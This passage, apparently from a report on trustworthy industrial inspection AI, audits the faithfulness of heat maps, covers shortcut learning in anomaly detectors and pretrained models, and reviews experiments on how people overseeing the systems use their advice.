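In May 2026, Jia and colleagues applied these tests to the four wafer-map networks whose accuracy appeared earlier. They used attention rollout for ViT-Tiny, the plain transformer, and Grad-CAM for the other three. Swin-Tiny is also a transformer, but it has no class token, and its last layer produces a grid like a convolutional network's. They trained each network three times from different starting weights and tested each trained version on 198 wafer maps, 22 from each class. They set deleted pixels to zero, the value for the background outside the wafer.

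The table gives the deletion scores. The first column averages the three training runs, and the others come from one run per network.

| Network and its usual map | Usual map | Random order | RISE | Usual map, blurring instead of zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 0.211 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.432 | 0.475 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
| ResNet18 with attention modules, Grad-CAM | 0.495 | 0.498 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
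| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.525 | 0.508 | 0.130 | 0.681 |

For the two convolutional networks, removing pixels in the order given by Grad-CAM was no better than removing them at random. Deleting the top-ranked tenth of pixels lowered ResNet18's confidence by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.49 for ViT-Tiny with its rollout map. This is partly because ResNet18's maps had nearly the same blob in the upper left corner for wafers of every class. DenseNet121's blob was usually in one of the lower corners, although the two networks have the same balanced accuracy. On one wafer with failures in the centre, DenseNet121's Grad-CAM map highlighted the lower left, but covering parts of the wafer in turn showed that the network was sensitive to the centre.

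These blobs would have passed a common check for stability, because a map changes little if its blob is always in the same corner. Jia and colleagues also measured how much each map changed when they slightly rotated or shifted the wafer or added noise. DenseNet121's maps were among the most stable, with an average similarity of 0.89 out of 1.

The advantage of ViT-Tiny appeared in all three training runs and in eight of the nine classes. The exception was Near-full, where almost every chip has failed and there is little to locate. The advantage was large, between 0.95 and 1.21 times the typical spread among individual wafers, although the abstract's figure of more than 1.1 does not hold for the comparison with Swin-Tiny. The four networks also ranked in the same order on the 140 wafers that all of them classified correctly. This is evidence against the explanation that ViT-Tiny, the least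 accurate of the four, came out ahead only because weaker networks rely on fewer pixels.

Jia and colleagues suggest that a map is more faithful when the method uses the parts of the network that produce the decision, as rollout does with attention. Two further tests on wafers support this. Grad-CAM on the same ViT-Tiny scored 0.492, about the same as random order, and attention from the last layer alone scored 0.367, so both using attention and tracing it through all the layers helped.

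RISE did even better, with scores around 0.1 for all four networks. The convolutional networks therefore did depend on particular pixels, and Grad-CAM did not identify them. Part of RISE's lead may come from the test itself, since RISE identifies pixels by setting regions to zero and the test also sets pixels to zero.

With blurring, both convolutional networks moved ahead of both transformers. Jia and colleagues call this a reversal, although the order was not exactly reversed. Blurring a tight cluster of failed chips may leave enough of it for the network to recognise, which would penalise a map that marks only the cluster. The audit gives no random-order score for blurring, so it doesn't show whether 0.559 is a good result. Zeroing also has a problem, because it creates holes that no real wafer has.

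### The same audit on photographs

Jia and colleagues repeated the audit on 200 photographs of defective products from MVTec AD, with networks pretrained on ImageNet and one training run each.

| Network | Deletion, usual map | Deletion, RISE | Overlap of usual map with defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 with attention modules | 0.413 | 0.886 | 0.133 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.509 | 0.709 | 0.102 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.671 | 0.938 | 0.141 |
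| ViT-Tiny | 0.770 | 0.656 | 0.244 |

Here Grad-CAM beat RISE on all three networks that use it, and rollout had the worst deletion score of the usual methods. Finer masks worsened RISE's score on ViT-Tiny, raising it from 0.656 to 0.989 or 0.914 depending on the grid size, though this test used only 50 images. One possible reason for the high scores is that these networks only separate good products from defective ones. A blank patch on a bottle may itself look like damage, so the network may still classify the bottle as defective however well the map ranks the pixels.

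ViT-Tiny's maps overlapped most with the real defects but scored worst on the deletion test. Overlap is the area that the map and the defect share, divided by the total area they cover together. It is low for every network, partly because the hottest half of each image counted as marked, which is far more than a small defect covers. An inspector comparing the maps by eye would probably have preferred ViT-Tiny's, although they were the least faithful by the deletion test.

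### An auditor with one heat map

If a supplier shows an auditor an image of a rejected part with a red patch over the scratch, that is weak evidence that the network used the scratch. The patch might be in the same place on every part, and even a method that does well on average can fail on a particular image. ViT-Tiny averaged 0.211 on wafers, with a standard deviation of 0.233 between images.

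She can ask for the maps of a few other parts with defects in different places. If the red patch does not move, it has little to do with the defects. She can also ask someone to delete the patch, then an equally large area elsewhere, and compare the drops in confidence. Repeating this test with a different replacement for the deleted pixels is worthwhile, since that changed the ranking in the audit.

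Jia and colleagues recommend that suppliers provide deletion scores with their heat maps, the scores for random order and RISE, and a description of how the test removed pixels. They suggest using RISE offline because it took 4,000 runs of the network per image, whereas rollout needs one. Given the results on MVTec AD, a good RISE score on one product may not carry over to another.

Accepted parts are harder to audit. On wafers without a failure pattern, Grad-CAM often produced a blank map, and all four networks had deletion scores of 0.59 or more with their usual maps. When a part is "good" because nothing is wrong with it, there may be no small region for a map to highlight. But the network also labels the defective parts it misses "good", so heat maps are least informative for the verdict where an undetected error is most expensive.

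### Using two maps to find missed defects

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust Deep Neural Networks?*, try to find these false accepts by comparing heat maps. For every part the network classifies as good, they make one Grad-CAM map for "defect" and another for "good". They also make a map with FullGrad, a method that collects gradients from all the layers and gives almost the same picture for either category. In their examples, FullGrad tended to mark anything that stood out from the background, so its map resembled the "defect" map when the network had missed a defect, but not when the part was good.

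They turn each map into a marked area *E* and calculate how much better FullGrad overlaps with the "defect" map than with the "good" one:

$$\Delta IoU = IoU(E_{\text{defect}}, E_{\text{FullGrad}}) - IoU(E_{\text{good}}, E_{\text{FullGrad}})$$

*IoU* is the same overlap measure as above. If the two overlaps are 0.5 and 0.1, the difference is 0.4. The system flags any accepted part with a difference above 0.2 as suspicious.

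A stronger version first makes faint defects more prominent by changing the image slightly, in two small steps along the gradient that raises the "defect" score. The main test used KolektorSDD2, a set of surface photographs with 894 good and 110 defective test images. The table shows what still passes after the suspicious parts are removed.

| Network and check | Defective parts that pass | Good parts that pass |
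|---|---|---|
| VGG16, no check | 19 | 887 |
| VGG16, confidence below 0.95 is suspicious | 17 | 874 |
| VGG16, map comparison | 9 | 823 |
| VGG16, map comparison on altered images | 2 | 419 |
| VGG16 with attention modules, no check | 14 | 881 |
| Same, map comparison | 4 | 763 |
| Same, map comparison on altered images | 0 | 250 |

Dong and colleagues emphasise the last row, where no defect gets through. But that check also flags 631 good parts to find 14 bad ones, so people would have to inspect most of the production again. They acknowledge this drawback and say that many of the flagged parts look defective. On an older set with 121 test images, the basic comparison also let no defects through, but the network had missed only one to begin with.

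They conclude that confidence is a poor guide to errors, because many missed defects passed with high confidence. Their figures do not show that heat maps are a better guide. The confidence check caught 2 missed defects and wrongly flagged 13 good parts, while the map comparison caught 10 and wrongly flagged 64, which is nearly the same ratio. A stricter confidence threshold might have caught as many defects as the maps with about as many false alarms, but they report results for only one threshold.

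The ratio would be much worse in a factory where defects are rare. At the plant that makes 1,000 parts a day, one of them defective, the basic comparison for VGG16 would flag about 72 good parts a day and one extra defective part every 11 days. A person would have to recheck roughly 800 good parts for each extra defective one, and would still have to notice the defect.

### Where, but not why

Even a perfectly faithful heat map shows only where the evidence was. In the polished steel example, the map would highlight the scratch whether the network had responded to its length, depth, brightness or direction. The maps for a permitted 1.9 mm scratch and a forbidden 2.1 mm one would look almost the same. The auditor would know that the network had used the scratch, but not whether it was applying the limit on the drawing.

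Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, illustrates this with a photograph of a dog. The map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". She criticises the habit of showing only the map for the correct answer, since the viewer then cannot see that the maps for wrong answers would have been equally convincing.

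Anomaly detectors have the same limit. PatchCore's map shows the distances that determine the anomaly score, so it correctly shows which part of the image produced the score, but not what was unusual there.

### Networks built to be readable

Rudin's alternative is to build models that people can read, rather than explain models that they can't. She argues that an explanation which matched the model perfectly would make the model unnecessary, so any separate explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it is wrong in a tenth of them, nobody can tell in advance which tenth. Even an explanation that matches every verdict can give the wrong reason, because it may use a feature that usually occurs alongside the one the model uses. A separate explanation also gives engineers a second model to debug when something goes wrong.

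The first argument applies best to explanations that imitate the model's verdicts, which heat maps do not do. RISE, for example, measures how the network itself behaves on masked images. Rudin suggests calling such results "summaries of predictions", which would describe a RISE map more accurately than "explanation".

Several designs make an image classifier more readable. A prototype network compares parts of the new image with stored parts of training images and adds up the similarities, so the earlier scratches that a mark resembles explain why it was labelled "scratch". A concept network first estimates properties that people have named, such as the length of a mark and whether it touches the sealing line, then uses a simple formula to calculate the verdict from those properties alone. Fuzzy rules resemble written rules, but their conditions can be partly true. If the failed chips on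 a wafer are "near the edge" to a degree of 0.8 and "in a closed ring" to a degree of 0.6, a rule that requires both might support Edge-Ring to a degree of 0.6. Jia and colleagues describe Park and Kim's fuzzy-rule system for wafer maps as readable by design and robust to wrong labels.

A program can also learn readable rules from examples. Rudin gives the problem as a trade-off between errors and length, where *f* is a possible set of rules and *n* is the number of training examples:

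$$\min_f \left(\frac{\text{misclassified examples}}{n} + \lambda \cdot \text{size}(f)\right)$$

With λ = 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it corrects the classification of at least 1% of the training examples. People decide how much accuracy to give up for a shorter list of rules, and they can read the list.

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate. Her best evidence comes from tabular data. Three rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted new arrests in Florida about as well as COMPAS, a commercial score with more than 130 inputs. In her work predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data, and understanding the results helped the team find errors in the data and improve the predictions. But pixels, unlike age and previous arrests, are not meaningful before learning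 starts. Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages for images and claims only that some forms of readability can be built in without losing accuracy.

Selvaraju and colleagues argue the opposite, that engineers should keep the most accurate network and explain it without changing it. They cite CAM, an earlier method that required a simplified final stage so that the heat map could be read directly from the network's weights. This change raised one network's error rate on ImageNet from 30.4% to 33.4%. That is a substantial loss of accuracy for a map that still shows only where the evidence is, but the result comes from one early design and is weak evidence about prototypes or concepts.

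In Bosch's inspection system for injector needles, written rules improved the result because they added knowledge about the sealing line that the networks lacked. Such rules would be harder to write for brushed steel or wood. Rudin also concedes that readable models take more computing, expertise and analysts' time.

In prototype and concept networks, the readable stage is usually computed from features that nobody can read. A prototype network may present two marks as similar when the similarity depends on lighting. A concept network may output a length of 2.6 mm that it inferred partly from something else in the picture. Unlike with a heat map, though, an auditor can check the 2.6 mm against a microscope measurement, and an engineer can change the limit applied to it.

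Rudin proposes that organisations introducing a black-box model should have to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. A plant could ask its supplier for the same information, to learn how much accuracy, if any, it gains by accepting a rule that nobody can read.

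## Correct verdicts reached for the wrong reasons

When a plant accepts a rule nobody can read, it is usually because the rule did well on test images. But a test score only measures how many verdicts were right, and a network can get them right by using a feature that predicts the verdict in the test data but has nothing to do with the defect. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut.

### How a shortcut passes the test

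Suppose a plant photographs good parts on the production line. Scratched parts are rare, so the staff set them aside and photograph them later in a laboratory, where the light is slightly bluer. Engineers mix the photographs, train a network on 80% of them and test it on the other 20%. A network that measured only the colour of the light would get every test image right, while one that detected scratches would miss some faint ones and might score 95%. On the line, where the light is never as blue as in the laboratory, the first network would accept every scratched part.

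Training strengthens any feature that correlates with the label, as with the reflection in the photograph of a stain, so it favours the first network. The test doesn't expose the problem because its images come from the same line and bench as the training images.

Relying on a shortcut is also called the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early 20th-century Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts, a commission of experts had apparently confirmed the horse's ability. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then had people ask questions without knowing the answers, and Hans failed because he had been reading cues in the questioner's posture.

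*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes an early case in image recognition. A classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag that appeared in many of the horse pictures, and this could not be detected from its accuracy.

### Three anomaly detectors in 2020

An anomaly detector trains only on good parts, so it cannot learn to associate a background feature with the label "scratch". It can still reject a scratched part because of something other than the scratch. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) examined three detectors for this problem on MVTec AD. The first compared an image's raw pixels with those of the training images, the second was an autoencoder, and the third used a pretrained network to compute an image's features and measured their distance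 from a fixed centre.

They made heat maps with a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a detector's score among the pixels, and compared each map with the outline of the real defect. Their "Clever Hans score" is the detector's AUROC minus the agreement between map and outline, measured on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. The table shows one product for each detector, with agreement calculated as AUROC minus the Clever Hans score.

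| Detector and product | AUROC | Agreement with defect | Clever Hans score | What an example map marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels, wood | 94.7 | 32.1 | 62.6 | The grain, much more than the small holes |
| Autoencoder, bottle | 95.0 | 25.9 | 69.1 | Fine details near the edge, not the large contamination in the centre |
| Pretrained features, zipper | 92.4 | 17.5 | 74.9 | The edge of the fabric, much more than the open zipper |

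The Clever Hans score is a rough measure. A detector that guesses, and whose heat map misses the defect completely, scores 50, although it is right only by chance. The raw-pixel detector's third-highest score was for zippers, where its AUROC was only 61.4%. The score is also meaningful only if the heat maps show what the detector actually relied on, and the study did not test this by changing the images.

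As a remedy, Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues averaged the standardised scores of the three detectors, hoping their different weaknesses would cancel out. The detector with pretrained features had a better AUROC than the combination, but they ranked the combination first because it had a lower Clever Hans score. They did not show that it would perform better in a factory.

### Better images, worse detection

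In 2024, Kauffmann and colleagues did test a detector on changed images. (*Nature Machine Intelligence* published a version of the study in 2025. The figures here come from the preprint of August 2024.) Their main example was D2Neighbors, a simple detector that stores the good training images $u_j$ and compares a new image *x* with them pixel by pixel:

$$f(x) = \text{softmin}_j\, \lVert x - u_j \rVert^2$$

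The soft minimum is close to the smallest of these distances but also depends on other nearby images. The study kept the five MVTec AD product types on which this detector did well: bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood. The detector's average F1 on them was 0.92, and it missed 4% of the defective items.

To find out what produced these scores, the researchers extended the relevance analysis to frequencies. An image can be written as a sum of wave patterns, from low frequencies (slow changes in brightness across the whole picture) to high frequencies (changes from one pixel to the next). The researchers inserted a step that converts the image into these patterns and back, which leaves the anomaly score unchanged but allows relevance propagation to divide it among frequencies as well as pixels.

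Most of the score came from pixels on the defect, but a noticeable part came from irrelevant background, mainly at high frequencies. At those frequencies the detector responded to wood grain, toothbrush bristles, specks on the pills and text printed on the capsules, none of which is normally a defect. The defects appeared mostly at middle frequencies.

The researchers then changed the software that shrinks the photographs to 224 by 224 pixels. The original method keeps only one pixel from each small area, including its noise. The new method, called antialiasing, blends neighbouring pixels, which smooths the noise out. Although the images were better, the average F1 fell to 0.80 and the share of missed defects rose from 4% to 26%.

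An invented example shows why. If camera noise is independent from pixel to pixel, averaging 16 pixels reduces its squared size to a sixteenth. Suppose the noise in a stored photograph and the noise in a new one each add 32 to the squared distance, a defect adds 30, and the threshold is 80.

| New photograph | Noise in stored photograph | Noise in new photograph | Defect | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
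| Good part, old software | 32 | 32 | 0 | 64 | Accept |
| Defective part, old software | 32 | 32 | 30 | 94 | Reject |
| Good part, new software | 32 | 2 | 0 | 34 | Accept |
| Defective part, new software | 32 | 2 | 30 | 64 | Accept |

The defective part now gets the same score a good part used to get. It still scores 30 points higher than the good part, so a threshold of 50 would separate them, but the engineers set the threshold at 80 when every photograph was noisy. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute behind the study, reports in its announcement *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models* that a decrease in noise can lead a detector to classify every item as normal.

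An overseer would struggle to notice this failure. The scores of good parts fall too, so after the upgrade the plant would see cleaner pictures and fewer rejected parts, which both look like improvements.

### What the blur layer restored

Since the trouble came from high frequencies, the researchers removed them by blurring each image before it reached the detector, in both training and use. The blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the 11 by 11 pixels around it. The table gives average F1 for three versions of the raw-pixel detector and for PatchCore.

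| Detector | Old software | New software | Old software, with blur | New software, with blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels, absolute differences | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Raw pixels, squared differences | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Raw pixels, fourth powers | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The first three rows differ because higher powers give large differences more weight. Suppose noise changes 100 pixels by 1 each and a defect changes one pixel by 10. With absolute differences, the noise contributes 100 and the defect 10. With squares, both contribute 100. With fourth powers, the noise still contributes 100, but the defect contributes 10,000. The detectors that gave noise less weight lost less when the noise disappeared.

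The blur is easy to understand and takes little computation, and it gives people back some control because an engineer can say what kind of detail the detector will ignore. But it is also an acceptance criterion, because it affects which defects the detector can find. A crack one pixel wide would be much fainter after blurring, and results on five product types do not show that a detector would still find it. The blur did help on toothbrushes, where the defects include thin bent hairs, raising PatchCore's F1 under the new software from 0.64 to 0.98.

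The test was also an easy one for the blur, because the new resizing software removed the same kind of detail that the blur does. The blur would do little against an ageing lamp, which changes brightness gradually across the whole image and so mainly affects the low frequencies.

The researchers simulated the change on benchmark images and did not observe these failures in a factory. The largest losses were in a simple pixel detector, not a deep network. PatchCore's loss came mostly from toothbrushes, where its F1 fell from 0.89 to 0.64. Its average F1 on the other four product types fell only from 0.93 to 0.91. The researchers suggest that smoothing weakened the toothbrushes' thin bent hairs too much for PatchCore's pretrained network to detect them, but this is only a possible explanation because the frequency analysis covered only D2Neighbors.

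The old resizing method was also a poor choice. Antialiasing is the default in torchvision, a widely used software library, so many systems would start with the better images. A plant that later switched to the old method would presumably have the opposite problem, because the added noise would push good parts over the threshold.

### Flaws inherited from a pretrained model

PatchCore, like most recent inspection systems, takes its features from a network that somebody else trained for another purpose. Every system built on such a network can inherit its flaws. BIFOLD calls these pretrained models a single point of failure.

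The clearest example in the 2024 study is a classifier that recognises COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The researchers trained this simple classifier on features from PubMedCLIP, a version of the image-and-text model CLIP adapted to medical images. They combined 2,597 X-rays taken at one American hospital before the pandemic with 535 from a mixed public collection on GitHub. All 342 COVID-positive images were in the GitHub collection.

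The classifier was right 88.6% of the time, averaged over positive and negative cases. It made no mistakes on the hospital's images. On the GitHub images, it reported COVID-19 in 10 of the 25 images from patients who did not have it (40%). With so few images, the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 60%.

The researchers then examined why PubMedCLIP gave two COVID-positive X-rays similar features. They used BiLRP, an extension of relevance propagation that shows how much each pair of regions, one from each image, contributes to the similarity. In the examples, much of the similarity came from text printed on both X-rays, not from the lungs. The hospital's negative images typically had different markings in the upper right corner. Negative images from GitHub lacked these markings, which would explain why the classifier so often labeled them positive.

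CLIP itself had a similar weakness. In a test with eight kinds of truck, a classifier built on CLIP used a logo in the corner of the image to recognise garbage trucks. When the researchers added such a logo to every test image, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%, and more than half of the errors were other vehicles labelled as garbage trucks. Classifiers built on two other pretrained models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, lost almost no accuracy.

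Adding a logo is better evidence than the heat maps, because it changes the verdict only if the classifier uses the logo. *Feature salience* (2026) argues that explanations reflect how conspicuous a feature is more than how useful it is for the task, so a heat map may highlight text on an X-ray just because the text is conspicuous.

The researchers repaired CLIP without retraining it by switching off the ten feature maps in an early layer that responded most strongly to text. Accuracy on the images with logos returned to 85.0%. Switching off 20 lowered it to 81.2%, even on the original images, so the repair depended on knowing which maps to switch off and how many. A plant that uses a pretrained model through a supplier's servers cannot make this repair.

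### The method or the data

A shortcut like the blue light on the bench comes from how people collected the data, and collecting it differently can remove the shortcut. Kauffmann and colleagues claim that in unsupervised learning, shortcuts come more from the learning method than from the data. More photographs of good wood would not fix D2Neighbors, because every photograph has new noise and the detector cannot learn that noise is irrelevant.

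The 2020 study gives a mathematical version of this argument for its raw-pixel detector. An image with many thousands of pixels is almost equally far from all *N* training images. The soft minimum over those distances, with a parameter γ that controls how soft it is, then simplifies to approximately:

$$o(x) \approx \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2 - \frac{\ln N}{\gamma} + \text{constant}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average of the training images. The other terms are the same for every part, so the detector in effect measures how far a part's image is from this average. The average of many images of wood shows hardly any grain, so the grain of each new piece counts as a departure from normal. A larger training set only makes the average smoother.

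The evidence from anomaly detectors supports the claim fairly well. The three detectors in 2020 had the same good images but tended to respond to different wrong features. In 2024, changing only the power in the distance formula reduced the loss from 0.19 to 0.08. The data still matter, because D2Neighbors could not have relied on noise if the photographs had contained none.

The claim is weaker for pretrained models. CLIP, unlike SimCLR and Barlow Twins, was trained on captioned pictures from the internet, so differences between their results may come from the data as well as the method. In the X-ray case, all the positive images came from one collection, which alone would have made a classifier more likely to recognise the collection instead of the disease.

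If the claim is right, the standard advice to collect more good parts will not remove this kind of flaw, and a plant has to change the detector or its input.

### Backgrounds and lighting in newer tests

Researchers have since changed more obvious things than the resizing software. In *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision*, Diaz-Bone, Caraballo and colleagues (2026) replaced the plain backgrounds of MVTec AD's ten object types with random textures. They report scores out of 100 and use the same measure for all methods, but do not name it.

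| Method | Original backgrounds | Textured backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| U-Flow | 98.1 | 96.3 |
| PatchCore | 98.2 | 89.1 |
| MMR | 97.2 | 80.5 |

The first two methods were indistinguishable on the original benchmark, even though one was far more sensitive to the background. A textured background is unusual, so a detector that marks it is working as designed. The drop shows that the learned rule also covered the background, although an engineer who saw only tests on plain backgrounds could easily have assumed it was limited to the part.

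The result is milder with real photographs. Diaz-Bone and colleagues cite an AUROC of 75.2% for PatchCore on images of aircraft engine blades taken under the training conditions. The AUROC was 74.1% with different backgrounds and 74.6% with different lighting, but fell to 60.1% with a different camera angle.

Lighting matters more in some other tests. *Robust Distribution Alignment for Industrial Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift* (2025) reports that the AUROC of a detector called CFLOW-AD on MVTec AD fell from 91.6% to between 51% and 61% under four types of artificial image corruption. After changes in brightness or contrast, another detector, RD4AD, tended to mark the whole product or background as defective. A plant would notice that failure quickly because it would be rejecting nearly every product, whereas the defects D2Neighbors misses can go unnoticed.

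*Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) separates one detector's results on MVTec AD 2 by lighting condition. Underexposed images lowered its scores, while overexposed images changed them little. In one altered lighting condition, one version's AUROC fell by 5.1 points and another's by 1.7, but their scores for marking defective areas fell by 4.3 and 9.3 points respectively. A plant that compared only the drops in AUROC would choose the second version, even though its defect maps worsened more.

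These performance scores also need no threshold and compare only images taken under the same light. If dim light lowered every anomaly score by the same amount, the performance scores would not change, but a factory with a fixed threshold would miss more defects, as in the resizing example.

A single scratch can look different along its length. *Sequential PatchCore* (2025) describes an inspection model that missed sections of long scratches where the scratches passed between bright-field lighting, which makes the surface look bright, and dark-field lighting, which makes it look dark.

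### Attempts at a cure

Diaz-Bone and colleagues tried to make the detector ignore the background. A person outlines the part in one or a few reference pictures, other networks find the same outline in each new picture, and software removes anomalies outside it. On the engine blades, this raised AUROC from 84.7% to 85.8%. But the outlines cut off some defects at edges and fractures, so the researchers had to widen them by 40 pixels. They left out transistors because the method conflicts with logical defects. Presumably, the software would treat the place where a component is missing as background.

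The researchers also added computer-generated pictures of good parts to make the training set more varied. This helped on the blades but made the detector slightly worse at marking defects on MVTec AD, where many of the generated "good" parts looked defective.

Other fixes use explanations to find the shortcut. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) planted three shortcuts in pictures of handwritten digits: a stripe, a dotted line and a small signature. The paper then used several established explanation methods, including a frequency-based form of relevance propagation, to guide the removal of the shortcuts. For the stripe and the dotted line, which are spread across the image, these methods did no better than leaving the network unchanged. The paper reports better results for its own method, so an independent comparison would be useful. The failure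 of the established methods may still be relevant to D2Neighbors, whose shortcut was also spread across the image.

Testing for a shortcut is much easier when someone already suspects it. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) notes that without labels for the suspected feature, such as the background of each picture, it is hard to tell a sound network from one that is right for the wrong reasons. Its method automatically searches for features shared by images that belong to different classes but that the network puts in the same class. At the plant with the laboratory bench, it would be enough to photograph 20 good parts there, because a network that relied on the blue light would reject all of them.

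## What human reviewers catch and miss

The usual safeguard against errors that nobody suspects is a person who looks at parts and can overrule the machine. The errors this person can correct depend first on which parts they see.

### Where the reviewer sits

| The person's job | Parts the person sees | Errors the person can correct |
|---|---|---|
| Decide with the system's advice | Every part | False accepts and false rejects |
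| Review rejects | Parts the system rejected | False rejects |
| Review uncertain cases | Parts with scores near the threshold | Both kinds, but only where the system was unsure |
| Act on complaints | Parts that somebody complained about | Errors that hurt someone who can complain |

Reviewing only the rejected parts takes little work because most parts are good, but the reviewer never sees the defective parts that the system accepts. Suppose 100 of 10,000 parts are defective, and the system rejects 93 of them along with 200 good parts. A perfect reviewer would release all 200 good parts, but the other seven defective parts would still leave the plant. A reviewer who also released five of the 93 by mistake would raise the number of defective parts leaving the plant to 12.

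At a fixed threshold, reviewing rejected parts can save good ones but cannot reduce the number of defective parts that reach customers. Review can reduce false accepts only indirectly. If a person recovers the good parts, the plant can use a stricter threshold, which catches more of the defective ones.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reproduces a scale by Parasuraman and colleagues with ten levels of automation. At level 4 the computer suggests one course of action, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if a person approves, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person. In a plant that reviews only rejected parts, scrapping a part needs a person's approval, as at level 5, while accepting a part involves nobody, as at level 10. The statement that "a person reviews the system's decisions" would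 be true only of its decisions to reject.

### How many people review takes

Having people look at every part on a fast line would take many inspectors. One vendor's figure for such a line is 2,000 parts a minute, and factory workers in an experiment described below took about 4.9 seconds per image. At that pace, the line would need 2,000 × 4.9 / 60, or about 163 people looking at once without a break.

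| Line | Looking at every part | Looking at 1% of parts |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 parts a minute | 163 people at all times | 1.6 people at all times |
| 75,000 parts a day, as on the connector line in Vietnam | 102 hours a day | 1 hour a day |
| 1,000 parts a day, as in SwitchOn's example | 82 minutes a day | 49 seconds a day |

The first line runs too fast for people to review everything, but on the last line one person could look at a whole day's production in a morning. A plant that says human review is impractical should therefore be able to support that claim with its own numbers.

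When people can check only 1% of the parts on a fast line, which parts they check matters as much as how many. If they look only at rejects or at parts with scores near the threshold, they will miss the defective parts that the system confidently accepted. They can find those only by checking a sample of accepted parts.

### Circuit boards at Siemens

A reviewer can look at a part and still misjudge it, especially when a machine has already assessed it. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, tested this with workers at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland. In the summer of 2021, they ran the experiment with all 56 people available on one shift. They excluded six who ran out of time and two who approved every board. The remaining 48 had an average of 13.8 years of work experience.

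Each worker judged the same 200 photographs of circuit boards in random order and had 35 minutes for the whole set. Together, the workers made 9,600 judgments. Twenty-eight of the boards had a defect, such as a missing or wrong component. The screen showed a faultless board for comparison and an algorithm's quality score from 0 to 100. The researchers told the workers that a score below 90 meant a defect was more likely and that the algorithm could be wrong, but not how often it was wrong.

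The study randomly assigned 26 workers to receive a heat map with the score and 22 to receive the score alone. Both groups saw identical scores, so the map was the only difference in the advice. The table converts the published rates into average numbers of boards per worker.

| | Defective boards approved, of 28 | Good boards rejected, of 172 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers with the score only | About 5 | About 8 | 88.6% |
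| Workers with the score and heat map | About 2 | About 1 | 96.3% |
| The algorithm alone | 2 | 3 | 95.6% |

The map improved balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.3 to 12.0. Both groups took about five seconds per board, so the map did not slow the workers down.

The workers who had only the score did worse than the algorithm that produced it. They would have made fewer mistakes by rejecting every board with a score below 90 and approving the rest without looking. Nearly all their mistakes came from overruling the algorithm when it was right. They did this in 6.5% of those cases, which comes to about 13 mistakes per worker over 195 correct predictions. The algorithm was wrong about five boards, and the workers overruled it in 95 of 110 judgments on them (86.4%), so following wrong advice added less than one mistake per worker.

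Workers who had the heat map overruled 96.9% of the wrong predictions (126 of 130 judgments) but only 1.4% of the correct ones. A worker who sees a score of 70 knows that something may be wrong somewhere on a crowded board. If the map also marks the place, the worker can compare that spot with the faultless board and see whether a component is missing.

Even so, workers with the map caught only about as many defects as the algorithm did alone (93.0% against 92.9%). They found nearly all the defects the algorithm had missed, but each also approved close to two defective boards it had flagged. Their small advantage in balanced accuracy came from rejecting fewer good boards.

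Every group in the experiment was given a score, so it cannot show whether an opaque score is worse than no help. The figures for wrong predictions also come from only five boards, although the difference between the groups was statistically significant.

A more serious limit concerns the algorithm, which was not a neural network. In the supplement to their preprint, Senoner and colleagues explain that it compared each photograph with pictures of faultless boards, using structural similarity, the measure that Bergmann and colleagues had applied to autoencoders. The heat map therefore showed where the board looked different from a good one, which was also the basis of the score. It had no hidden rule to misrepresent. The result is good evidence that showing people where to look helps them, but it doesn't show that a heat map made for a deep network would help as much. (One of the researchers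 acknowledges funding from Siemens and declares no competing interest.)

### Radiologists and a deep network

The second experiment by Senoner and colleagues did use a deep network, DenseNet121, with heat maps from Grad-CAM. In early 2024, 113 radiologists in the United States judged 50 chest X-rays online, seven of which showed at least one lung lesion. The researchers randomly assigned 52 of the radiologists to see the heat map as well as the score, and the other 61 to see only the score.

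| | Factory, score only | Factory, with map | Radiology, score only | Radiology, with map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The network alone had a balanced accuracy of 82.2%. The radiologists with only a score again did worse than the network, and those with a map did slightly better. The map reduced false alarms from about 14 of the 43 healthy X-rays to about 10, but it did not help the radiologists find lesions.

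The last row matters most for oversight. In the factory, the map helped people tell right advice from wrong. Radiologists with a map followed the network more often whether it was right or wrong, which looks more like greater trust than better judgment.

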